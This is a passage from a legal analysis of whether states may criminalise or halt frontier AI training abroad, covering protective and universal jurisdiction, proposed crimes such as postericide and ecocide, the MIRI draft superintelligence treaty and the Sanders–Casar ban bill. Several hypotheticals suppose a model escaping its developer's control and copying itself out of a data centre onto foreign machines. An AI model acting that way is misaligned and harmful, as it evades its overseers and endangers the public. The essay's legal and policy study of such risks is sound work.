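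Two years later, states agreed on a rule for such emergencies. The 1969 Intervention Convention lets a coastal state act against a foreign ship on the high seas, after an accident, to prevent "grave and imminent danger" to its coast from oil. The coastal state must first consult the ship's flag state, except in cases of extreme urgency. Its measures must be proportionate, and it owes compensation for any damage they cause beyond what was reasonably necessary. The test of proportionality takes into account both the extent and the probability of the harm, and State E would want a court to assess a training run by the same two factors.

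The convention is useful to State E because it does not require the captain to have been hostile. But it lets a coastal state act only after a ship has had an accident, and only when the threatened harm is both serious and imminent. A model that has escaped its developer's control and is copying itself onto machines in other countries is closer to that situation than a training run that is going according to plan, which is more like a tanker on its normal route.

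The Torrey Canyon is also a precedent more for enforcement than for lawmaking, because Britain destroyed the wreck without claiming that British law had governed the ship's voyage. Like Canada, Britain acted at sea and so did not have to enter another state's territory.

Nuclear power is a better test of what states accept on land. The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive material over much of Europe, though nobody at the plant had meant to harm other countries. States responded by negotiating treaties, first on early warning and emergency assistance and later on reactor safety. European governments did not try to license Soviet reactors under the protective principle, although they had far better evidence of danger than anyone now has for a particular training run. They may have held back for political reasons, given Soviet military power, but their restraint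 still leaves State E without the state practice it needs.

### Would other states believe the threat?

State E's claim to jurisdiction is much more useful if other states accept it. State E can arrest an engineer who changes planes at its airport, but otherwise it depends on extradition, and most extradition treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Customary international law also develops from what states accept, so a claim that every other government rejects will not become law.

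Resar reports that some scholars would let each state decide for itself what its essential interests are. On that view the fourth premise is unnecessary, because State E's own belief would be enough. Hong Kong's belief about Chu would be enough too. The *Sensor* judge did not take this view in 1982, since he decided for himself that the American embargo fell outside the protective principle.

State E could not prove the 0.1% figure to another government, because no accident record supports it. Governments' statements are therefore better evidence of what they might accept.

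The American order on Fable and Mythos in June 2026 and the European Commission's warning in September that it could recall models show that governments take the danger of frontier models seriously, but neither goes as far as State E needs. The order restricted who could use the two models, and the Commission was talking about models on its own market. The American chip rule of November also falls short, because it put no limit on how much American companies could train. A government can believe a model is dangerous in a rival's hands without believing that training it endangers every state.

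The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 is probably more useful to State E. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed it along with the EU. They warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or unintentionally, and so came close to admitting that danger can exist without hostile intent. But the declaration is a political statement that binds nobody. It gives no probabilities, and the response it proposes is research and cooperation.

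A specific finding would persuade other governments more than a general estimate would. If laboratories in several countries had found the same dangerous ability in the developer's last model, other governments could accept State E's claim about that developer without agreeing on the risk from AI in general.

### A law that fits the threat

Even a real threat does not justify every law meant to address it. A ban on all training above a fixed number of operations would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, since developers can train a more capable model with the same amount of computing. State E would have a better case for a law that applied only to training runs far larger than those of any model with a good safety record, or to successors of models that had failed a test for a dangerous ability.

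The law would also have to bind State E's own companies. If State E forbids foreign training while its own laboratories train models just as large, other states will reasonably conclude that it is protecting its industry. The ban may also do nothing to stop the training in State C, and it is hard to call a ban necessary for survival if it would not prevent the danger.

State E's case also depends on what State C is doing. The Harvard drafters defended the protective principle on the ground that the country where the plot took place often did nothing about it. If State C licenses the run, inspects the data centre and can halt the training, State E can hardly say it has been left unprotected. An exemption for adequately supervised runs would narrow State E's law and give State C a reason to supervise them.

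### If every state had the same power

Even if all five premises are true, the argument faces a further objection. Any ground that entitles State E to forbid the run in State C also entitles every other state to forbid it, because they all face the same danger. That ground also covers developers in every country, including those that train in State A under State A's own rules. As Transnational Litigation Blog explains, customary law has no rule for deciding which of several valid claims takes priority.

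Supporters might accept this because, if a training run could kill people everywhere, perhaps every government should be able to forbid it. The developer would not face contradictory orders, since it could comply with every ban by not training. Resar similarly argues that individuals suffer much less from being subject to many laws if the laws are alike.

The laws would probably differ, however. One state might set its limit at 10^27 operations and another at 10^24, and a developer that wanted to obey both would have to follow the lower one. The most cautious government would then set the rule for everyone. Governments would also disagree about what counts as a threat. An authoritarian state could claim that a foreign chatbot endangers its political independence by telling its citizens about a massacre, and issue a warrant for the engineers who trained the chatbot.

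States could also use protective jurisdiction against halt laws. Suppose State C relies on the developer's models to defend its power grid and its army. State C could argue that State A's halt law threatens its security, and prosecute State A's officials when they visit. Immunities that engineers lack would protect some of these officials, but State C's argument has the same form as State E's. It arguably satisfies the rule better, since State A would be deliberately trying to stop something that happens in State C.

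The United States raised much the same worry about the Arctic in its 1970 protest. The answer was a treaty rule with fixed conditions, which stopped the power from spreading to other seas and purposes. Protective jurisdiction over AI might be tolerable if it covered only risks of mass death, required evidence that outsiders could check, and applied equally to the claiming state's own developers. A state can put those limits in its own statute, but it can't make other states adopt them. Resar thinks unilateral protection will not work against truly global threats such as pandemics and climate change. A danger that comes equally from any country with enough chips looks like another such threat.

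### Resar's two links

Resar, writing as a law student, proposes a test that would stop governments from defining their interests however they like. To use the protective principle, a state would have to show both a link between the conduct and its essential interests and a link between the person and the state.

To judge whether a claim of jurisdiction is linked to essential interests, she looks mainly at what other states do. She borrows this test from trade law, where Austria once argued that its limits on penicillin imports were necessary for its defence. A review panel answered that other countries managed without such limits, so Austria could too. Likewise, she presumes that a claim is unlawful if almost no states punish the conduct it covers. A state may, however, rely on common practice, for example if most states punish espionage committed abroad.

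A new danger would fail this test because no practice exists yet. She therefore allows a state to rely on other evidence: open negotiation with affected states, a close analogy to a threat that states already regulate abroad, or proof of effects at home.

A person's link with a country can come from living there, owning property there or having served in its army. One example is William Joyce, an American who broadcast for Nazi Germany. In 1945 Britain's highest court upheld his conviction for treason because he had been using a British passport. A person with no history in a country can still create a link by doing something with substantial and foreseeable effects there.

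| Question | State E | State A |
|---|---|---|
| Do most states punish such training abroad? | No | No |
| Has it negotiated the law with others? | It could | It could |
| Is there a close analogy? | Arctic shipping, weakly | The same |
| Are there effects at home? | Only predicted ones | Only predicted ones |
| Does the developer have ties with the state? | None except the risk | Many, from its origin and staff |

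State E's claim to protective jurisdiction would probably fail. It could strengthen the claim by consulting State C and other governments before passing the law, but its only link to the developer is the predicted accident. It would therefore need to show that the accident is foreseeable, and its claim under the effects principle failed on that same point.

State A has a stronger argument based on ties, because some of the 180 foreigners may have worked there for years before moving to State C and may still own homes there. An engineer with that history is fairly similar to the residents in the older treason cases, but one the company hired in State C last spring has no tie with State A. State A also cannot point to widespread practice, and its strongest ties are with people and companies over which it can often claim jurisdiction through nationality or territory anyway.

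The test is easier to meet for dangers that most governments already recognise, so the first state to see a new one is in the weakest legal position. Canada would have had trouble meeting it in 1970. Resar might reply that Canada's claim became respectable only after the negotiations that led to Article 234, and that she wants to encourage such negotiations. That reply seems right for a danger that develops over 12 years, but it is less reassuring if a training run will finish in three months.

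The test is also not law, so no court has to apply it. Governments that like the protective principle's current vagueness have little reason to adopt the test.

### An excuse instead of a right

In 2014, Noah Bialostozky, a United Nations lawyer, proposed instead treating protective jurisdiction as an excuse for an otherwise unlawful act, much like self-defence. A state would have to show a grave and imminent threat, and its use of jurisdiction would have to be a proportionate response.

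If State E has a right to apply its law to the developer, State C has no legal complaint. If State E has only an excuse, it is interfering with State C's authority and has to justify itself, and it may still owe compensation even if the excuse succeeds. Under Resar's test, a state could keep a permanent law in force for any conduct that met it, whereas an excuse would have to be argued from the facts of a particular danger.

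Resar objects that "grave" and "imminent" are as easy to stretch as "essential interests", and that governments have been stretching "imminent" for years to justify attacks on terrorists. She also dislikes bringing ideas from war into peacetime law. Her objections are stronger against the comparison with self-defence than against necessity, the other excuse Bialostozky has in mind. Necessity is not mainly a rule about war, and the International Court of Justice has given "imminent" a fairly demanding meaning.

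The International Law Commission set out the conditions for necessity in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community as a whole. A state that helped to cause the danger can't rely on necessity. *State Responsibility in Relation to Border Crossings* prefers necessity to self-defence as a justification for using force against armed groups in a country that won't stop them, but concludes that the conditions for necessity make it even harder to invoke.

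The leading case on necessity is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1997. Hungary had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube, then abandoned its part of the work because it feared for its drinking water and wildlife. The Court accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but it rejected Hungary's plea of necessity because the dangers were uncertain, Hungary had other ways to deal with them, and it had helped to bring about the situation. The Court said that a distant peril could still be imminent, but only if it was "certain and inevitable".

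An accident with a probability of 0.1% is neither certain nor inevitable. State E could reply that the peril is the exposure to danger, which begins as soon as the model exists. The Commission's commentary gives this some support by allowing a state to act under some uncertainty if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. But this allowance is for doubt about the details of a well-supported danger, and it probably does not cover an accident that most experts expect never to happen.

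The requirement that the act be the only way to avert the peril is just as difficult to meet. State C can shut down the data centre, so State E must at least have asked it to. Prosecuting one engineer who passes through State E's airport would probably not stop the run, so it could hardly be the only way to avert the peril. State E could more easily meet the requirement concerning harm to State C, since losing the income from one data centre is unlikely to threaten an essential interest. State E would lose the excuse altogether if its own companies had helped create the danger, for example by financing the run.

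The plea becomes plausible in an emergency. Suppose the developer's tests show that the model is trying to copy itself out of the data centre, and State C's government refuses to act. A supplier in State E can cut off a service that the run depends on, but a treaty with State C forbids this. State E could then argue that the danger is near, that diplomacy has failed and that breaking the treaty will help. The excuse would last only as long as the danger, so State E would have to restore the service once the model was contained, and it might have to pay for the interruption.

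## Universal jurisdiction and a possible crime of reckless AI development

State E's claim under the protective principle is weak mainly because its only tie to the developer is the risk it faces. Universal jurisdiction requires no tie, so a state can use it to try foreigners who acted abroad and harmed only other foreigners. If it covered reckless AI development, every state could forbid the training run in State C.

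Section 413 of the Restatement (Fourth), which Open Casebook reproduces, lists piracy, the slave trade, genocide, torture, war crimes, crimes against humanity and some terrorist acts as examples of offences "of universal concern". Because these are only examples, the list can grow, but the section doesn't set out how a new offence is added.

### Why piracy and torture qualify

Lawyers give two reasons for universal jurisdiction. One is the gravity of the crime. The Center for Justice and Accountability's *Universal Jurisdiction* describes people who commit such crimes as "enemies of all mankind", whom any nation may hold to account. The other is that no state with an ordinary claim to jurisdiction can or will act. Broomhall describes universal jurisdiction as filling the gap that the ordinary grounds leave.

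Piracy fits the second reason better. The 1982 law of the sea convention defines it as violence or robbery for private ends, on the high seas or in another place outside every state's jurisdiction. The same robbery in a harbour is an ordinary crime for the coastal state to punish. If gravity were the reason, the location would not matter. Wartime privateers also seized ships much as pirates did, but they had a government's licence, and other states did not treat them as pirates.

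The history of the slave trade shows that the gravity of a wrong did little by itself to give states jurisdiction over foreigners. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, and in 1816 a British ship captured a French slaver, Le Louis, off West Africa. The English admiralty judge Sir William Scott ruled the capture unlawful the next year. He reasoned that the trade was not a crime under the law of nations while several nations still allowed it, and that Britain had no right to search foreign ships in peacetime. Britain then spent decades negotiating treaties that let its navy search foreign ships. State E is in a similar position because it wants to stop foreigners from doing something their host state permits.

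Genocide and torture usually happen on some state's territory, but that state's officials are often responsible and it will not prosecute them, so both reasons for universal jurisdiction apply. In 2022 a German court sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian colonel, to life in prison for crimes against humanity at a detention centre in Damascus. The government he had served was still in power and was very unlikely to try him.

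Steiner, in *Three Cheers for Universal Jurisdiction*, notes that this newer use has caused serious conflicts between states, particularly when the defendants are from a major power. After people filed complaints in Belgium against American leaders over the wars in Iraq, the United States threatened in 2003 to withhold money for NATO's new headquarters in Brussels. Belgium narrowed its law within months. A small country that charged engineers from an American or Chinese AI company could expect similar pressure.

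*The Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction* calls prosecutions under universal jurisdiction "vanishingly rare" and finds that most concern people who had injured the prosecuting state in particular.

### Does a training run fit either reason?

An AI disaster that killed everyone would be worse than any crime now subject to universal jurisdiction, but a training run may never hurt anyone, whereas torturers and pirates attack people. International law does punish some acts before any harm follows. Inciting genocide, for example, is a crime even if nobody responds, but the speaker must intend genocide. An ordinary developer intends no such harm, so the argument for universal jurisdiction would rest only on the gravity of the possible outcome.

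The second reason fits even less well, since the data centre is in State C's territory and State C can shut it down. A developer licensed by State C is more like a privateer than a pirate, because a government has approved its actions and can be held responsible for them.

Supporters could point to torture instead, and say that State C is unwilling to act because it profits from the data centre. Unlike torture, however, allowing a large training run breaks no rule that every state accepts. State C's refusal to prosecute can create a gap only if the training is already an international crime.

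Running a data centre on a ship without a flag, or in a region without a working government, would be more like piracy. The lack of a state to police it would explain why other states might prosecute, but would not in itself make the conduct a crime.

### Treaties that require states to prosecute or extradite

People often use "universal jurisdiction" for a narrower kind of jurisdiction created by treaty. Under the 1970 Hague Convention on hijacking, for example, a party that finds a suspected hijacker on its territory must either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors, wherever the hijacking took place. This duty binds only the states that joined the convention, whereas universal jurisdiction under customary law is a permission that holds against all states.

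An American appeals court relied on this difference in 2003. Ramzi Yousef had bombed a Philippine airliner on its way to Japan, killing a Japanese passenger. The court held that customary law gave no universal jurisdiction over terrorism, since states could not agree on a definition of it. It still upheld his conviction for the bombing, partly because a 1971 treaty on attacks against aircraft covered the crime.

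The 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism is a closer model for AI because it covers preparation. A person commits an offence by unlawfully possessing radioactive material with intent to kill, even if they never use it. But the convention requires intent, so a reckless reactor operator commits no offence under it. No treaty of this kind covers AI training.

### Postericide

In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) proposes a new international crime called postericide, which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity".

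A person could commit postericide without anyone dying. The prosecutor would have to show that the conduct was of a type that creates or worsens an "extinction mechanism", a process that would wipe out humanity if it continued. McKinnon compares this to drunk driving, where the prosecutor has to prove how much the driver had drunk, not that he was about to hit someone. She expects that usually only groups, such as states and multinational companies, could do something so dangerous, so courts would need rules for deciding which individuals to hold responsible.

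An accident that killed all 50 million people in State E would leave more than 99% of humanity alive. Postericide would therefore cover the example project only if the same accident could go on to threaten everyone else.

AI may also fail a test that McKinnon borrows from the philosopher Henry Shue. The test lets people ignore exact probabilities if the possible loss is massive, prevention is not too expensive, and the danger is significant because its mechanism is well understood and the conditions for it are building up. McKinnon names AI as a possible source of catastrophe, but she puts it among dangers with far less evidence and theory behind them than climate change. Better evidence about how models escape control could change that assessment.

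McKinnon acknowledges that international criminal law has no precedent for crimes of endangerment. She also worries that the people responsible might go to great lengths to hide their work, which could increase the danger. This seems a serious problem for AI, since a secret training run would probably have less outside supervision than a public one.

A developer who sincerely believes a training run is safe does not commit postericide, because McKinnon's version of recklessness requires the person to be conscious of the danger. Drunk driving is different in this respect, since a driver over the limit is guilty however safe he feels. A halt law with a fixed training level can likewise make a developer guilty whether or not he believes the run is safe.

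Some developers would find it hard to claim that they saw no danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation. A prosecutor would quote such a statement, but someone can think that AI in general is very dangerous and still believe that his own company's next model is safe.

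### Ecocide

The campaign to make ecocide an international crime has got much further. According to *The Crime of Ecocide*, by The Promise Institute for Human Rights, an expert panel led by the lawyers Philippe Sands and Dior Fall Sow drafted a definition in 2021 for the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. *200 Words to Save the Planet* (Mackintosh, 2021) sets out the text, which defines ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts" committed with knowledge that they are substantially likely to cause severe environmental damage that is either widespread or long-term. "Wanton" means with reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits.

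A developer who believes the run is safe does not know of a substantial likelihood of damage, so he is not guilty. A developer who accepts a 0.1% risk probably isn't guilty either, because 0.1% is hardly a substantial likelihood. If the run is lawful, the prosecutor would also have to prove that it was wanton, and the developer would reply that the expected benefits were enormous.

The crime of ecocide also has a different aim, which is to protect the environment itself. ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question* includes an argument that the crime is valuable because it treats environmental destruction as wrong regardless of its effect on people. An AI-designed disease that killed only humans would fit this crime awkwardly, although the panel's definition of severe damage mentions grave impacts on human life.

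In September 2024, Pacific island states proposed that the International Criminal Court recognise ecocide as a crime (PINA, *Pacific islands submit court proposal for recognition of ecocide as a crime*, 2024). It was still a proposal in November 2026, according to Mehta's *Criminalising Catastrophe* (2026). If the court's members adopt the amendment, it will bind only those that accept it, and neither the United States nor China is a member. It would also give jurisdiction to the International Criminal Court, not to State E's own judges.

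### Intentional destruction and crimes against humanity

*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* argues for a crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, which would not cover accidents. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that states could extend crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately seek superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". At present, as Mehta explains, a crime against humanity must be part of a widespread or systematic attack directed against a civilian population. The words "directed against" raise the same difficulty here as they do in the protective principle.

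States are negotiating a treaty that would require its parties to prevent crimes against humanity and prosecute them in their own courts. In *Hope*, Sadat and Radhakrishnan (2026) wrote in October that the treaty's supporters would have to redouble their efforts to make it strong. Those supporters may not welcome a new argument about AI.

| Offence | Developer believes the run is safe | Developer knows of a small risk and goes ahead | Developer wants a disaster |
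|---|---|---|---|
| Postericide (proposed) | Not guilty | Guilty if the danger is near extinction | Guilty if the run could cause near extinction |
| Ecocide (proposed) | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Guilty if environmental damage is likely |
| Omnicide (proposed) | Not guilty | Not guilty | Covered |
| Crimes against humanity | Not guilty | Not guilty | Possibly guilty once an attack begins |

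### The draft superintelligence agreement

A treaty could ban the training itself, whatever the developer believes. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted one. It defines superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. If the example project's 20,000 chips were H100s running at 40% of their top speed, they would pass the upper limit in about a day and a half.

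Under Article I, each party promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone else from doing so within its borders and jurisdiction. It must also assist, or at least not impede, other parties' reasonable measures to stop such development in states outside the agreement.

Article VIII forbids parties from assisting prohibited research, including by funding, hosting or supervising it. The commentary describes a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third, which is almost exactly the arrangement in the example project. If States A, B and C all joined, each would have to stop its own part, and nobody would need to decide where the training took place.

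Under Article XI, a party accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If this does not resolve the dispute, the complaint can go to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council can require more monitoring, make a party give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

Article XII defines these actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A party may take them against any state or company, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that the target is developing superintelligence or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and outside emergencies the party must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The party must publish its reasons and the conditions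 under which it will stop, and the Executive Council reviews what it did. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

These are powers to enforce, not to prescribe, so a party that disables a data centre in State C does not make its criminal law apply to the engineers there. Article IX requires criminal or other penalties, but only for each party's domestic researchers. The agreement could reach the engineers when they travel by borrowing the Hague Convention's duty to prosecute or extradite.

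### What the agreement could require of State C

Suppose States A, D and E join the treaty but State C does not. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state unless that state accepts them in writing. State C would not have to stop the run, admit inspectors or answer a complaint within five days.

The duty not to impede binds only the parties. State D, as a party, could not obstruct a reasonable measure against State C, but State C is not a party and keeps all its rights. It could treat sabotage of the data centre as an unlawful act and respond to it. The draft bases Protective Actions on the right of self-defence, but the UN Charter ties that right to an armed attack, and a company's training run is hardly an armed attack. The parties cannot widen the right of self-defence at State C's expense by agreeing among themselves.

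Scher and colleagues defend Article XII by arguing that deterrence is central to the agreement and that written conditions may help prevent misuse. This is a reasonable case for putting the threat in writing, but it does not give the parties authority over a state that never joined. The threat could even undermine the agreement. Under the Vienna Convention, a state's consent is void if others obtained it by threatening force in violation of the Charter, so if State C joined to avoid an airstrike, it could later claim it was never bound.

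The parties have a better argument against a state that joins and then leaves. Under Article XV, a party can withdraw with 12 months' notice but remains subject to Protective Actions. Treaty law allows some terms to survive withdrawal if the treaty provides for it, and a former party would at least have agreed to that clause. The Charter's limits on force would still apply.

The parties could pressure State C by refusing to sell it chips or denying visas to its officials. To impose a legal duty, they would need the UN Security Council, which can bind every UN member. In 2004 it required all states to pass laws against helping terrorists and other private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In 2006 it imposed sanctions on North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. With the United States and China leading the coalition, two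 of the Council's five vetoes would no longer be an obstacle, but Russia, Britain or France could still block a resolution.

### What would have to change

Current law gives no state universal jurisdiction over AI training. No treaty makes reckless training an international crime, and no state is known to have prosecuted a foreigner under universal jurisdiction for training a model abroad.

For customary law to change, many states would first have to make such training a crime at home. These would have to include the countries with frontier developers and large data centres, since the rule would matter most there. Several states would then have to apply their laws to foreigners with no link to the prosecuting state, claim a legal right to do so, and meet little protest from the defendants' own governments. The bills to ban superintelligence would contribute to the first step if they passed.

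Ecocide shows how far apart these steps can be. Belgium's ecocide law came into force on 1 September 2026, and two weeks later Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News* reported that Croatia's government had sent a similar law to parliament. The group's *Where Ecocide Law Is Happening* adds that Mauritius made ecocide a crime in April. These laws are evidence that some states consider ecocide criminal, but not that Belgium may try a foreigner for clearing a forest in his own country.

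Universal jurisdiction over torture took decades to develop. The UN General Assembly condemned torture in 1975 and adopted a convention against it in 1984. In 1999 Britain's highest court allowed the extradition of Chile's former ruler Augusto Pinochet to Spain on torture charges, but only for acts committed after Britain had incorporated the convention into its law. Hardly any government openly defended torture in those years, whereas many now compete to host AI training. A host state could also remain outside a new customary rule by objecting from the start and continuing to object, unless the rule gained the same status as the ban on torture, which binds every state even if it objects.

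## Drafting a halt law that reaches abroad

Even when international law allows a state to forbid a training run abroad, the ban can fail because of how the legislature worded it. American courts apply a presumption against extraterritoriality, reading a federal statute as covering only domestic conduct unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, domestic rules like this one, more than international law, are the main limits on how far American law reaches.

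The presumption against extraterritoriality is a rule for reading statutes. Courts assume that Congress usually has domestic problems in mind and doesn't want to cause a conflict with another country by accident. Congress can overcome the presumption with one clear sentence, but it can't change international law that way. Since 1804, American courts have also had a separate rule of reading ambiguous statutes so that they don't violate international law. A halt law therefore has to say explicitly that it applies abroad and stay within a ground of jurisdiction that international law accepts.

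Suppose State A's courts read statutes as American courts do.

### The two steps

In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued it in New York, alleging that managers at its mortgage business in Florida had inflated that business's value. The Supreme Court first found no clear sign that the American ban on securities fraud applied abroad. It then decided that the ban's "focus" was the purchase and sale of securities, not the deception. The investors lost because they had bought their shares in Australia, even though much of the alleged deception took place in Florida.

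A halt law could fail in the same way. If a court decided that the law's focus was the computation, the run in State C would count as foreign even if engineers in State A directed it. State A can reduce this risk by making it a separate offence to direct a run.

*Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013) concerned Nigerians who accused oil companies of helping Nigeria's armed forces attack villagers. They sued under a 1789 statute that lets foreigners bring claims in American courts for certain violations of international law. The Court applied the presumption to that statute too. It didn't need to identify the statute's focus, because everything relevant had happened abroad, and it added that a company's mere presence in the United States would not be enough. *Nestlé USA v. Doe* (2021), a case about child slavery on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast, held that general corporate decisions made in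 the United States were not enough either. If a developer's managers approved budgets in State A, that probably wouldn't make a foreign run domestic, unless the halt law specifically forbade approving them.

The Court set out the two steps in order in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016). The European Community had sued an American cigarette maker under RICO, a statute against organised crime, for allegedly helping drug traffickers launder money. RICO makes a pattern of other listed crimes an offence. Because some of those crimes expressly cover conduct abroad, the Court held that RICO's criminal provisions reach abroad to the same extent. But it separately examined the clause that lets private parties sue, and held that it requires an injury in the United States. State A's drafters should therefore attach their words about foreign conduct to every part of the law that needs them, including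 any power to order a shutdown.

The most recent of these cases, *Abitron Austria v. Hetronic International* (2023), was about trademarks. Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction machines, had won about $96 million from former distributors in Europe, mostly over sales outside the United States. All nine justices agreed that the award could not stand as it was, but they split 5–4 on the second step. Four thought the focus of the law was consumer confusion, so it would apply to foreign sales that were likely to confuse Americans. The majority required the relevant conduct to occur in the United States. As of September 2025, Transnational Litigation Blog still treated *Abitron* as the Court's latest statement of the test.

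The split in *Abitron* matters for a halt law. A prosecutor in State A could argue that the law's focus is the safety of people in State A, and that a run in State C that endangers them is therefore a domestic matter. The four justices might have been open to that argument. It fails under the majority's approach because the conduct takes place in State C, even though the danger is in State A. State A could still rely on the effects principle, if international law allows it, but only by writing it into the statute.

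### Why "any person" is not enough

A ban on training by "any person" may not be enough to reach training abroad. In *Kiobel*, the US Supreme Court said that general terms such as "any" and "every" do not overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality. The Court had also read "any" narrowly in 2005, when it held that a conviction in Japan did not count under a law barring gun possession by people convicted of a serious crime "in any court".

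An employment case had already shown how hard it was to meet the test without an express clause. Ali Boureslan, an American citizen, worked in Saudi Arabia for Aramco, an oil company then incorporated in Delaware. After losing his job in 1984, he sued for discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The statute defined employers and commerce broadly. It also exempted the employment of foreigners outside the United States, which seemed pointless unless the statute covered citizens there. In March 1991 the Supreme Court ruled against him because neither provision clearly stated that Congress intended the law to apply abroad.

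Congress amended the law that November so that "employee" includes American citizens working in foreign countries. If an American employer controls a foreign company, the amended law presumes that the American employer committed the foreign company's discrimination. The law does not cover the foreign operations of a foreign company that no American employer controls. To decide whether an American employer controls a foreign company, courts consider how far the two businesses' operations are connected, whether they share management, who controls labour relations, and whether they have common ownership or financial control. The amendment also exempts discrimination that is required by the law of the country where the workplace is.

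An express clause can still be badly drafted. Less than a month after *Morrison*, Congress tried to restore the government's power to bring cases over foreign securities fraud. But it gave the courts "jurisdiction" over such cases, when *Morrison* had just explained that a statute's reach abroad depends on what it prohibits, not on which cases a court can hear. Lawyers argued for years about whether the amendment had changed anything, until a federal appeals court gave effect to it in 2019. State A should write that the *prohibition* applies to conduct abroad.

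Prosecutors have one argument for reading a criminal law more broadly. In *United States v. Bowman* (1922), several men had plotted on a voyage to Rio de Janeiro to bill a government-owned shipping corporation for oil it never received. The fraud statute did not mention conduct abroad, but the Court applied it to the American defendants because people can easily defraud the government from anywhere. Prosecutors still cite the case and could argue that a halt law protects the state in much the same way. The comparison seems weak, since *Bowman* distinguished crimes against the government from ordinary crimes that disturb public order. State A can avoid the argument by adding a sentence that says the law applies abroad.

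### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most ambitious American halt bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a permanent ban on building or deploying superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

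The ban also covers less capable systems. Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the ability to deceive humans and the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

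The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years "in some cases" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). *Reason* reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that permanently dissolves a company and cancels its charter.

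To address development in other countries, Sanders and Casar's proposal would make it American policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls, according to their short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Roll Call reports that the new department would have to work with the State Department on such agreements. These are ways to persuade or pressure other countries, but the summary contains no rule for Americans or foreigners who train a model abroad.

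The summary's main prohibition applies to any "person or entity". If the statute's operative text is no more explicit about foreign conduct, it would probably fail the first step. The policy on foreign development might even count against a wider reading, because a court could infer that Congress meant to deal with foreign projects through diplomacy. Sen. Bernie Sanders said in his office's 3 September press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that he wanted to ban such systems "at home and around the world". A prosecutor could quote him, but a sponsor's statement in a press release is poor evidence of a statute's meaning.

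At the second step, the list of forbidden acts would help the government, since each verb can describe something that happens on American soil:

| Forbidden act | Example of a domestic violation | Example outside the ban without an express clause |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | An engineer in California directs a run in Malaysia | An American engineer directs the same run from Malaysia |
| Possess | A company keeps a copy of the weights in Virginia | Its only copy is in Malaysia |
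| Fund | An investor in New York pays for the foreign run | A foreign bank pays for it |
| Deploy | A company provides the model to customers in Texas | It provides the model only to customers abroad |

The ban on funding is probably the most useful of these against foreign training. It would let prosecutors charge an American investor without showing where the training took place. The *Nestlé* ruling is less of an obstacle because paying for the system would itself be the offence, not background evidence of corporate control. The ban on developing is less certain, since a court would have to accept that directing the work remotely counts as developing.

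The largest gap is that the law would not cover the American engineer in Malaysia. International law clearly lets the United States regulate its own citizens there, so closing the gap would only require different drafting. The sponsors compare their prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. One such American law punishes support for a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme with up to 20 years in prison, and a single sentence in it gives the offence extraterritorial reach. The sponsors could copy that provision along with the 20-year maximum.

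A state can dissolve only companies formed under its own law, however it words the corporate penalty. In the example project, State A could close the developer's offices on its soil and bar it from doing business there, but the company would still exist in State B.

Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before the current session ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have a chance to redraft it. According to Reason, Casar has already said that a narrower bill against AI that improves itself would be a priority in the new Congress. He also told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. A clause covering Americans and American companies abroad would partly address their objection, because a developer could not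 escape the pause just by renting chips in another country.

### Three drafts for State A

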